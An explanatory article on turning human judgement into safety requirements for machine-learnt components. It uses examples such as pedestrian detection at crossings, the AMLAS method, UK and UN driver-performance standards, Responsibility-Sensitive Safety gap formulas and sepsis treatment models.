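# Turning human judgement into safety requirements for machine-learnt components

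## What people supply that written requirements leave out

Safety requirements state what each part of a car, an aircraft or a medical device must do for the whole to be safe, and engineers build and test against them. A machine-learnt component, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, often takes over a task from a driver, a pilot or a clinician. Much of what that person did never appeared in any document. Before anyone can train a model for the task, or judge whether a model is fit for it, somebody has to find the unwritten decisions, define and quantify them, and state them as requirements.

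A rule that drivers must stop for pedestrians at a crossing leaves a good deal to the driver's judgement. The driver must decide whether a man pushing a bicycle or a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, and whether a woman at the kerb is about to cross or is waiting for a bus. On a wet evening, the driver must also decide how sure to be that a dark shape between two parked vans is a pedestrian before braking, and how much risk to tolerate, since braking hard for nobody may cause a rear-end collision. A competent driver makes these decisions in a moment and would often struggle to state the rules behind them afterwards.

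While a person made these decisions, engineers could leave them out of the written requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for arguing that a machine-learnt component is safe. It notes that society may accept leaving an accountable human, such as a driver or a clinical professional, to interpret loosely worded risk limits. Licensing, training and the prospect of a court case made up for the missing detail.

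Engineering rules developed around people supplying what written requirements leave out. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) reports that aviation engineers working on conventional systems have applied numerical safety objectives only to hardware. To get a design right, they rely on a rigorous development process, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The paper also finds that current guidance on machine learning in aircraft does not explain how to derive a performance requirement for a learnt component from a numerical objective. The main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctions. It does not easily cover a camera and model that work as built but still mistake a pedestrian for a road sign. Newer standards such as ISO 21448 partly fill this gap.

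### How a learnt component gets its behaviour

Most of the components discussed here are built by supervised learning. Developers collect examples, here camera images, and people label each one with the answer they want from the model, such as a box around every pedestrian. Developers treat these labels as correct and call them the ground truth. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the AMLAS guidance, expresses this in notation. Each example x has a label y, developers assume that some unknown function f links the two, and training searches for a function h that approximates f. A training program runs the model on the examples, measures how far its answers are from the labels, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that distance, and repeats. One high-definition video frame holds more than six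 million values, so nobody could write h by hand. Developers want h to work on new images as well as on those used in training.

To see how developers score the result, suppose a detector runs on 100 images, 20 showing one pedestrian each and 80 showing none. It reports a pedestrian in 22 images and is correct in 18 of them.

- Two pedestrians go unreported. These are misses, or false negatives.
- Four reports concern nobody. These are false alarms, or false positives.
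- Recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, is 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent.
- Precision, the share of its reports that are real, is 18 out of 22, or about 82 per cent.

Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each report, and developers choose the threshold above which the vehicle acts. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into detections but adds false alarms.

People still make the driver's decisions when a machine-learnt component detects pedestrians, but they make them months earlier and often without noticing. The people who draw the boxes on the training images decide who counts as a pedestrian, and if they skip children on scooters, training pushes the model to skip them too. The confidence threshold sets how sure the model must be, and the balance between recall and precision implicitly sets how much risk is accepted. The question of whether a woman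 at the kerb means to cross may go unanswered, because a label that marks where she stands doesn't record what she intends.

Hawkins and colleagues note that developers often regard requirements as implicit in the data, and that leaving them loosely specified is part of the appeal of machine learning. This works poorly for rare events such as accidents, because a data set may contain few or no examples of them. Developers must still show that the system controls the risk of those events, and they need concrete requirements to do so.

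### The semantic gap

People can follow loose instructions because they supply the missing details. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) write that a person given a partly defined goal, such as driving from York to London, will "fill in" the necessary details on the way. Developers of an autonomous system transfer the decisions about those details to a machine, which lacks the understanding of context that people acquire from teaching and growing up. McDermid and colleagues call this the most fundamental difficulty in assuring autonomous systems and rank the use of machine learning second.

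The argument fits a pedestrian detector well, since the detector is trained only on labelled pictures. It fits a large language model less well, because its training data includes a great deal of text about how people behave, and Paterson and colleagues largely exclude such models from their method. Even if a language model predicts well what people want, a tester cannot check its output until somebody has written down the right answer.

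The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a component to do and what its written requirements state. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, trace it to three causes. First, the surroundings are too varied and changeable to describe completely. A city street, for example, mixes road users of many sizes and speeds, and new kinds of vehicle will join them. Second, the system is complex and hard to predict. Third, decisions pass from people to the system, including some that used to call for ethical judgement. This transfer matters most when no driver is ready to take over, because the specification must then define what the vehicle does in every situation, including those where it cannot reach a completely safe state.

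Hawkins and colleagues apply the same idea to a single component. They acknowledge that developers of avionics and infusion pumps face a milder form of the problem. They argue that the gap is significant because the model increasingly takes over perception and decisions from an accountable person.

A machine-learning model can learn from examples what nobody manages to write as a rule. Its developers no longer have to specify the behaviour, but they must demonstrate that the learnt behaviour matches the intent, and leaving the intent unwritten does not make that easier. Burton and colleagues, who say there is "no free lunch", give the example of a model that assigns an 83 per cent probability to a pedestrian occupying some part of a video frame. In the next frame, which a person could not tell from the first, the model rates the same object 26 per cent likely to be a human and 67 per cent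 likely to be a road sign.

Requirements engineers have a compact notation for what has to hold:

D, S ⊨ R

Here D stands for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification of the machine and R for the requirement. The line means that whenever D is true, a machine that follows S satisfies R. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an automated braking system that joins a learnt pedestrian detector to a conventional braking controller. R requires the vehicle to avoid collisions with pedestrians. Engineers can write S for the controller, but for the detector, S is mostly whatever training produced, and D contains assumptions that nobody stated because they came from the training images.

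Bennaceur and colleagues exposed some of these assumptions by varying the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction of crossing in a driving simulator. The simulated car sometimes failed to brake for children, who look small in the image, for people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. No engineer would knowingly assume that pedestrians always cross from the right. The runs covered only a few factors, all in simulation, so they illustrate how a hidden assumption surfaces but do not give a failure rate for real roads.

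Bennaceur and colleagues interpreted extreme fog differently, as a sign that the developers had not drawn the limits of the domain tightly enough. Those limits define the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is meant to work. A tight ODD is the crudest way to reduce the semantic gap. Burton and colleagues describe motorway systems that run only on certain stretches, in limited weather and without overtaking, and urban systems that stay inside areas with highly detailed maps. These restrictions limit what the vehicle can do. McDermid and colleagues use the name "operational domain model" for the same idea outside road transport, and they warn that designers cannot count on a system staying inside the domain. The design must also keep people safe while the system enters or leaves the domain, or when it is outside with no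 human able to take over.

### From hazard to test evidence

Engineers narrow the remaining gap by restating the demand several times, each time in terms closer to something they can measure. The table shows these restatements for the pedestrian crossing, from first to last. The component, ML and data rows are based on examples from Hawkins and colleagues, and the other rows fill in the remaining steps.

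| Link in the chain | What it contains | At the pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A situation that could lead to harm | The vehicle drives onto the crossing while somebody is on it |
| System requirement | What the whole system must do about the hazard | The vehicle stops before an occupied crossing |
| Component safety requirement | What one part must do, however engineers build it | At 50 metres, the detector identifies pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position |
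| ML safety requirement | The same demand in quantities measurable on the model's outputs | Position correct to within 5 pixels in each frame; presence of a person identified with an accuracy of at least 0.93; in all the stated lighting and whatever the person's pose |
| Data requirement | What the training and test data must contain | Images from all times of day, in sun, cloud, headlights and street lighting; each pedestrian's position marked at the point nearest the road |
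| Test evidence | Results that show whether the model meets its requirements | Scores on images that the developers did not use |

The component safety requirement depends on what else in the system could catch an error. If a second sensor that uses no machine learning also monitors the crossing, engineers can set a less strict requirement for the detector. They can do the same if a human supervises the system, although Hawkins and colleagues caution that they must account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In cancer screening, the requirement for a model likewise depends on how closely an independent clinician examines its results.

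Requirements can lose meaning at every link. To turn "near the crossing" into a defined area, somebody has to decide where its edge runs. Five pixels span a wider strip of road at 50 metres than at ten. The word "accuracy" is even less precise. The detector in the small count above judged 94 of its 100 images correctly, 18 with a pedestrian and 76 without. It meets the 0.93 requirement if accuracy means the share of images judged correctly, but fails if accuracy means recall, because it misses one pedestrian in ten.

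### AMLAS and its six stages

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, gives this chain a fixed order of work. Its product is a safety case for the component: a structured argument, with evidence, that the component is safe enough for a stated use. The stages are these:

1. In safety assurance scoping, engineers describe the component, the system and the surroundings, and settle which safety requirements fall on the component, without reference to machine learning.
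2. In requirements assurance, they translate those into ML safety requirements, which must cover at least performance and robustness, and check that the translation keeps the original intent.
3. In data management, they state how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and then assemble separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. In model learning, developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and select one that meets the requirements on the internal test data.
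5. In model verification, testers who are independent of the developers try the chosen model on data that played no part in its development, and add mathematical proof where they can.
6. In model deployment, engineers install the model on its real hardware, test it within the wider system and plan how to monitor it in use.

Engineers may have to return to earlier steps. For example, if verification shows that the detector fails in some fog, they may have to collect more images, train it again, or reconsider the requirement.

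Paterson and colleagues argue that the biggest challenge in building autonomous systems with machine learning is replacing or augmenting human decision-making, which draws on general intelligence, with a component that has specific capabilities. They raise this at the second stage of AMLAS because the ML safety requirements must make explicit the information that people normally leave implicit. Their ranking of this challenge is argued, not measured. McDermid and colleagues rank it similarly, but this is weak corroboration because five of the six people who wrote the AMLAS article also co-wrote that paper. Bennaceur and colleagues, who work at other universities, give more independent support by tracing failures of learnt systems to unstated assumptions.

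A project that applied AMLAS to a system recommending doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis also offers some support. Paterson and colleagues report that scoping the work and defining the ML safety requirements were a significant challenge, and that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe. The University of York's web page for the method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, lists that project with two other published cases, a satellite that detects wildfires and a pedestrian emergency braking system.

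AMLAS takes the system requirements, including the target for acceptable risk, as an input and assumes that they are right. It is intended mainly for supervised learning that ends before the system enters service; *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and reward. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question. AMLAS requires engineers to write down a threshold and justify it, but gives them no general formula for finding one.

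## Finding and writing down the decisions a person was making

Drivers nearing a zebra crossing often ease off the accelerator before anyone has stepped out. Some could explain that a parked van hid part of the pavement, while others would not remember slowing. To turn this habit into a requirement, engineers first have to notice it, then choose which part of the vehicle will be responsible for it.

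### Taking the task apart

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as repeating a cycle of four activities: it senses its surroundings, understands them, decides what to do and acts. In one of their examples, a barometer senses air pressure, and the system works out its altitude from the reading. A driver's work divides in much the same way. She sees a dark shape at the kerb, takes it for a child waiting to cross, decides to slow down and presses the brake. Engineers can use the cycle to organise a search for unwritten decisions:

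1. Break the task into steps small enough that each contains one judgement, from the first sight of the crossing to pulling away.
2. For each step, record what the person perceives, what they assume without checking, what they decide, and what they do when unsure.
3. Ask what harm could follow if nobody, and no part of the system, performed the step.
4. Assign each step that matters to the learnt model, to another component or to a limit on the ODD, and write down the assumption that goes with it.

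The driver notices that the parked van hides a stretch of kerb. She assumes that somebody may be standing there and decides to slow down. If she is unsure, she moves her foot over the brake. If she did not slow down, a child could walk out too close to the car for braking to help. Improving the pedestrian detector would not prevent that, because the child does not appear in the image until it is too late. The requirement therefore belongs to the planner, the component that chooses the vehicle's speed. The perception system only has to report which areas are hidden from it.

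Analysts need to record most carefully what people do when they are unsure, because written rules mostly cover situations where the facts are clear. An unsure driver can slow a little, look again or wait. A detector with one confidence threshold either reports a pedestrian or does not, so the system has no responses in between unless somebody designs them.

McDermid and colleagues propose two separate safety analyses that help with the assignment. The first identifies errors in the system's picture of the world that could lead to a dangerous decision. The second identifies decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. The van falls under the second, since the hazard would remain even if the detector found every visible pedestrian.

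Hawkins and colleagues then require engineers to record each assumption in the description of the operating environment or as an additional safety requirement, which some industries call a derived requirement. If a later analysis of the model's outputs reveals a new kind of failure, the engineers take it back to the system-level assessment and reconsider the hazard.

A limit on the ODD can also depend on the state of the vehicle. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, pairs the behaviours a system must perform with a "Minimum Equipment List" of the subsystems that must be fault-free in a given mode. One vehicle can have several such combinations. For example, a developer might allow crossings at 50 km/h when camera and radar both work, but only at 20 km/h when the radar has failed.

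### Where the unwritten decisions turn up

The obvious first step is to watch people work and question them. In a task analysis, an observer rides along or replays video, breaks the work into goals and smaller tasks, and asks the person to explain each one. Experts often struggle to explain what they do automatically, so interviewers usually learn more by asking about a particular incident (for example, when the driver first thought the boy might run) than by asking for general rules. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor built their critical decision method (1989) around questions about particular incidents.

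When British government officials asked the general question of what makes a driver careful and competent, they got general answers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, reports that respondents readily listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and taking particular care around vulnerable road users, but that no clear definition emerged. An engineer would still have to ask how early the driver should anticipate hazards and how much care is enough.

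Interviews also miss precautions that a machine-learnt component needs but a person does not. A driver who has recognised a pedestrian does not mistake them for a road sign a moment later, so no driver would mention guarding against that error.

Hazard analysis approaches the task from the other end. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins with the losses to prevent and the commands that control the process. Analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller:

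- fails to give a command;
- gives it when it should not;
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

When analysts use STPA to ask what happens if a driver stops braking too soon at a crossing, they find a decision that few drivers would think to mention, which is to keep the brake on after one child has crossed because another may follow. The analysts have to know how children behave near a school, because STPA does not supply that knowledge. Once they have established that late braking is dangerous, they still have to find the latest point at which braking is safe.

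McDermid and colleagues adapt a related technique, the hazard and operability study, to perception. Its users take each intended function and ask how the result could deviate from the intent. The adapted version adds deviations caused by sensor limits, weather and the learnt models themselves, so it is better than interviews for finding failures that no human driver would have.

Incident records show what has gone wrong, including combinations of events that analysts had not imagined. They contain little about the ordinary journeys on which a driver's judgement prevented harm. The Department for Transport reports that human error contributed to 88 per cent of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020, but nobody keeps a matching count of the collisions that drivers avoided. The department also warns that its statistics may not cover the full range of collisions, and that some police forces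 have had problems collecting the data.

Laws and codes of practice give engineers minimum requirements, but they were written for human readers. Under Rule 195 of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users in Great Britain, drivers must give way once a pedestrian has moved onto a zebra crossing. They should also give way to people waiting to cross, and be ready to slow down or stop. Only "must" marks a legal duty, so a developer has to decide whether to treat the "should" advice as binding too. Drivers also have to work out for themselves who is waiting to cross and what being ready involves.

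Some decisions lie outside the task. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. These predictions are highly sensitive to admission criteria, which differ between hospitals and change with the demand for beds. A task analysis that started after admission would miss the decision about whom to admit, which affects every record in the training data.

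These sources work better together. An interviewer can ask a driver the STPA questions, such as "what would happen if you let go of the brake now?", while both watch a recording. This can prompt the driver to explain steps that neither method would have revealed alone. The interviewer can then check the resulting list against incident records to see whether it would have covered past collisions.

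### A vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing

The table applies the procedure to a car in a town approaching a crossing without traffic lights. The figures are illustrative, and a real project would have to justify each one.

| Unstated human decision | Assumption made explicit | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A van hides part of the kerb, so slow down | Somebody may be standing in any area the sensors cannot see, and may step out at 2 metres per second | The planner keeps the speed low enough to stop before the crossing if a person emerges |
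| The woman at the kerb probably wants to cross | The system cannot read intentions reliably, so anyone within 1 metre of the crossing may step onto it | The learnt detector reports everyone in that strip, and the planner prepares to give way to all of them |
| The boy who went behind the bus is still there | A person who disappears from view stays nearby for at least 5 seconds | The tracking software keeps the boy's last position for 5 seconds |
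| That dark shape might be somebody, so ease off and look again | Some reports with low confidence scores concern real people | The learnt detector passes on reports below the threshold for full braking, and the planner slows gently until later frames settle the matter |
| One child has crossed, and another may follow | People often cross in groups | The planner holds the car until the crossing and both kerbs have been clear for 1 second |
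| The road is wet, so brake sooner | Wet tyres may provide only 5 m/s² of braking, against 8 m/s² in the dry | The planner uses the lower figure whenever the rain sensor detects water |
| The sun is dazzling, so slow right down | Low sun can blind a camera that has no fault | A separate monitor checks the contrast of the image, and the car slows or stops when it is too low |
| The school crossing patrol has stepped out with a sign, so stop | The model has not learnt to recognise the sign | The ODD excludes crossings with a school patrol during the patrol's hours |

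Only two of the eight rows contain requirements for the learnt detector. The planner, the tracking software, a separate monitor and the ODD cover the driver's other decisions, so a project that began by choosing an accuracy target for the detector would have missed most of what the driver did.

The last row also shows how far a developer can rely on the ODD. School patrols work at known places and times, so a map and a timetable are enough to avoid them, but a police officer directing traffic can appear anywhere. In its draft principles, the Department for Transport expects vehicles to detect and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services and other authorised officials, so a developer cannot use the ODD to exclude these encounters.

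Several rows trade one risk for another. If the car prepares to give way to everyone within a metre of the crossing, it will keep slowing for people waiting for a bus, and some drivers behind it will react late. A wider strip would protect more pedestrians and cause more needless braking. To choose the width, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Fixing the acceptable risk in advance

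A human driver makes that trade-off while driving, and a court may examine it afterwards. Hawkins and colleagues expect designers of learnt components to settle it during development, usually through repeated discussions between developers and experts in the field. They suggest looking for a criterion in the performance of an existing system, established standards, and the views of people who know the setting well. In cancer screening, for example, the acceptable rates of correct and false diagnoses would take account of the rates human experts achieve.

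Road regulators have mostly chosen the comparison with a human driver. They differ over how precisely to describe that driver.

#### The careful and competent driver in UK law

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the British government to prepare a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. British law already judges human drivers against the "careful and competent" standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out.

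The standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk, tired or distracted drivers. When an earlier government proposed it, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one.

The principles are still a draft, which the Department for Transport published in June 2026. They set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. According to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, by the technology trade association techUK, the department will now analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement. The Act's remaining provisions are due to come into force in late 2027. Developers who want to run vehicles without a safety driver before then can apply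 under the department's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), which already requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

International rules take the same approach. A United Nations forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The draft regulation used the competent and careful driver as its general standard. It relied on each manufacturer's safety case rather than a single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

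Britain's ten draft principles describe vehicle behaviour, such as responding to hazards with "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" and adapting to the road and weather. A designer cannot derive a detection rate or a stopping distance from this wording. techUK supports the approach but asks for further guidance on applying it. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne argue from the perspective of injured road users that a duty to "be considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the standard it should express.

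The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British fleets will be too small for some years to yield statistically significant results, and collision figures become available only after the government has authorised a vehicle. Deaths in particular are too rare for small fleets to provide enough data. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives a rate of about one death per 192 million miles driven in the UK and one per 74 million in the United States. By January 2025, the American robotaxi operator Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, less than American drivers cover on average between deaths. Less severe crashes are far more common, so they provide evidence sooner. The department cites Waymo research that found 85 per cent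 fewer serious-injury crashes over those miles, but notes that the result comes from one operator and may not carry over to Britain.

Koopman and Widen also doubt that comparing totals would settle the matter. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so the choice of roads alone could make an automated fleet look much better or worse than human drivers. A good total can also hide behaviour that no court would excuse in a person. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses.

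Two public bodies have tried to make the standard of a careful and competent driver testable. In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt the examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Both ideas give assessors something to observe, but a driving test samples only a small part of driving. Examiners can pass a learner after less than an hour because people who handle one crossing sensibly will generally handle the next. A learnt model may manage the tested crossing and fail at another with different paving. The Department for Transport reasons that vehicles that behave carefully and competently will, collectively, be as safe as careful and competent drivers. For learnt components,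 that inference is the weakest step in the argument, and developers will need much broader evidence than a test drive to support it.

#### The driver model in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over driving on motorways and similar roads. It describes the competent and careful driver in numbers. Its guidance on critical traffic situations includes a driver performance model for cases such as a car cutting in from the next lane. The simulated driver:

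- perceives a risk once the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane;
- takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk;
- takes another 0.75 seconds to begin braking;
- reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s², over a further 0.6 seconds.

At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking begins.

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that regulators use driver models to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. If the simulated driver would have avoided a collision, it counts as preventable, and the automated system must avoid it too. The test is therefore easier to pass when the simulated driver reacts more slowly. At 60 km/h, adding a quarter of a second to the reaction time adds about 4 metres of travel and moves some collisions out of the preventable group.

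The timings were disputed early on. In July 2021, associations of carmakers and parts suppliers submitted a paper headed "Concerns with proposed ALKS [automated lane-keeping system] performance model", according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* compares two of the regulation's driver models with real drivers. The researchers took 38 near-crashes caused by another car cutting in, all from a large study of everyday driving, and replayed them in simulation with each model in place of the driver. One model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three cases. An automated system judged against that model could therefore be excused for three collisions that real drivers had avoided.

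The sample favours the human drivers because it contains near-crashes but no cut-ins that ended in a crash. The result still shows that a precise model can differ from the driver it is meant to represent, so regulators need to check its parameters against recorded behaviour.

#### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, expressed a few common-sense driving rules mathematically. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), includes rules such as not hitting the car in front and taking care where visibility is limited. A vehicle that follows the rules should never cause a collision, and if every road user follows them and the model's assumptions hold, no collision occurs.

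For one car following another, RSS defines the smallest safe gap d as follows:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at rate B, while the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time and only then brakes, at a rate of at least b. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

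Suppose both cars travel at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The gap is then 16.7 + 1.0 + 43.6 − 17.4, or about 44 metres. If engineers require the rear car to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls to 29 metres, and at 8 m/s² it falls to 22. The formula is exact, but engineers have to choose this braking rate, and their choice can halve the gap. For comparison, Regulation 157 requires at least 26.7 metres at the same speed, according to the copy of its text at Lexploria.

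That choice requires the kind of judgement a driver used to make. A long gap makes it easier for other cars to cut in and may slow the traffic, while a short one relies on hard braking that a wet road may not allow. The pedestrian crossing raises the same difficulty. The planner in the table assumes that a hidden person steps out at 2 metres per second, but a running child can move twice as fast. The industry standard IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model should consider, but does not set their values.

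Defenders of formal models can accept all this and still prefer them. Drivers also assume some reaction time and braking force, but nobody can inspect those assumptions or correct them for every driver at once. Once engineers write them down, regulators can set the values, researchers can test them against recorded driving, and the public can object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that the alternative, showing statistically that a vehicle is safe enough, is impractical. They estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that developers would have to start again after each significant change to the software.

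The reply is persuasive about decisions but less so about perception, because the formula takes the other car's position and speed as given. If a learnt detector misses the car, the planner does not calculate a gap. RSS can therefore supply part of the requirement for the planner, but the detector needs separate requirements.

### An unwritten rule in the treatment of sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They normally change the vasopressor dose in small steps, because an abrupt change can make blood pressure dangerously high or low. Most doctors would consider this ordinary good practice and see no need to write it down.

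In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that recommends sepsis treatment, without stating clinicians' habit of avoiding large, sudden changes in dose. They trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate database. For each four-hour period, it chose one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Training rewarded choices associated with survival but took no account of how much the dose changed between periods, so a system of this kind could recommend the highest vasopressor level in one period and none in the next.

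In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues mapped the clinical workflow around a model that recommends treatment and analysed it for hazards. One of the major hazards was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. They turned the clinicians' habit of avoiding such changes into an explicit safety requirement, redesigned the model to meet it and evaluated the new version on past patient records. They also set out the argument and evidence as a safety case.

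Under the four-step procedure, the doctor perceives the current dose and blood pressure, assumes that the body needs time to adjust, and decides on a small change. When unsure, the doctor changes the dose slightly, watches the monitor for a few minutes and adjusts again. A model that makes one recommendation every four hours can't adjust the dose within minutes, so a limit on the size of each change has to partly replace this monitoring. Developers can penalise large changes during training, or add conventional software that blocks them.

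Festor, Jia and colleagues extended the approach in *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022). They drew on clinical experts and published research to define four hazardous situations, then counted how often clinicians and the original AI Clinician made an unsafe choice in each. The AI Clinician made unsafe choices less often than clinicians in three of the four, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. They then changed the reward to discourage unsafe choices and retrained the system, which became safer by these measures without losing estimated performance.

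Clinicians broke their own rules more often than a model that had never been given them. Some of their choices may have been mistakes. Festor and colleagues also suggest that clinicians may have acted on information about the patient that the records lack. For example, a patient who suddenly starts bleeding may need a steep increase in the dose, which a strict limit would block. The written constraint describes what clinicians usually do, but the team still has to find out when they would depart from it.

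Both studies used past records, so neither shows that patients would do better if doctors followed the recommendations. Jia and Habli worked on both studies and helped write the AMLAS guidance. Other teams have not yet shown that they would find the same hazards using the same method, though the 2025 adaptation of AMLAS to reinforcement learning gives them a published procedure to follow.

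## Defining what the model must recognise

One of the crossing requirements is that the detector must report everyone within a metre of the crossing. Before anyone can label a training image or count a missed detection, somebody has to decide who "everyone" includes. A woman walking across is an easy case, but a boy on a scooter may travel at three times her speed, a man in a wheelchair has a very different outline, and a girl behind a parked car may show only her hair and one shoulder. An actor on a bus-stop poster has a face, arms and legs, but the definition should exclude him because the car should not brake for a picture.

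Drivers recognise pedestrians without a definition. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that examples must supply the rest. Other words are just as loose. "Fire" might cover a gas flare at a refinery, stubble a farmer is burning on purpose, or peat smouldering below the surface. "Ill" can mean that a patient feels unwell, that a doctor has made a diagnosis, or that a test result has crossed a threshold. Doctors commonly diagnose diabetes when a measure of long-term blood sugar reaches 48 mmol/mol, yet a patient at 47 is in almost the same condition.

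The team can decide many of these cases by considering the hazard. If the aim is to avoid hitting people, the detector should report the boy, the man and the girl, and ignore the poster. That grouping can be too broad for the planner, though, because a boy on a scooter may emerge much faster than the 2 metres per second the planner allows for. The team may therefore need one definition of whom the car must not hit, and a finer one that separates people by how they move.

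### The specification objection

A software engineer might argue that a team able to state exactly what a pedestrian is could write an ordinary program to find one and would not need a learnt model. Salay and Czarnecki turn this into a rule for carmakers. Before development starts, the team must assess whether it can specify the safety requirement completely. If so, it must program the function instead of training it. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, cite that work and agree that machine learning is "arguably inappropriate" for safety-related uses where developers can detail the exact behaviour.

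The rule leaves machine learning with the functions that nobody can specify, but the usual safety methods depend on a specification. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, weighting each by the strength of the recommendation, and found that about half no longer apply without a specification.

A team can sometimes avoid defining a difficult term such as "pedestrian" by requiring detection of a broader category. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which includes every pedestrian, and meet it with radar, laser sensors and conventional signal processing. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this fails if the vehicle cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which is a person. It also fails in routine driving at a zebra crossing, because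 a car that gave way to every obstacle near the kerb would wait for litter bins and bollards.

Banks and Ashmore propose treating the training data as the detailed requirements, since the data determine much of what the model does. They list nine properties that developers would then have to establish, including that the data match the intent of the higher-level requirement and contain no contradictions. Salay and Czarnecki reject the data as a substitute for a specification, because a training set is finite and may not be representative, whereas a specification covers inputs that nobody has collected. Their position is stronger, since checking whether a label matches the intent requires a statement of that intent separate from the label.

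### Partial specification

The objection applies only to complete specifications, which allow exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification can allow several outputs and rule out the rest. It can be far too weak to build a detector from and still be strong enough to show that a detector is wrong, so Salay and Czarnecki ask developers to write the strongest partial specification they can.

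Some constraints are conditions on the category. If F(I) is the detector's answer for an image I, they take this form:

C_suf(I) ⇒ F(I) = yes

F(I) = yes ⇒ C_nec(I)

The model must output "yes" for every image that meets the sufficient condition, C_suf, and only for images that meet the necessary condition, C_nec. As a sufficient condition for a pedestrian, Salay and Czarnecki suggest an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up. The man in the wheelchair and somebody with one arm or a hidden head do not meet this condition, so it leaves the answer open for them. As a necessary condition, they suggest a height of less than 8 feet, or 2.4 metres.

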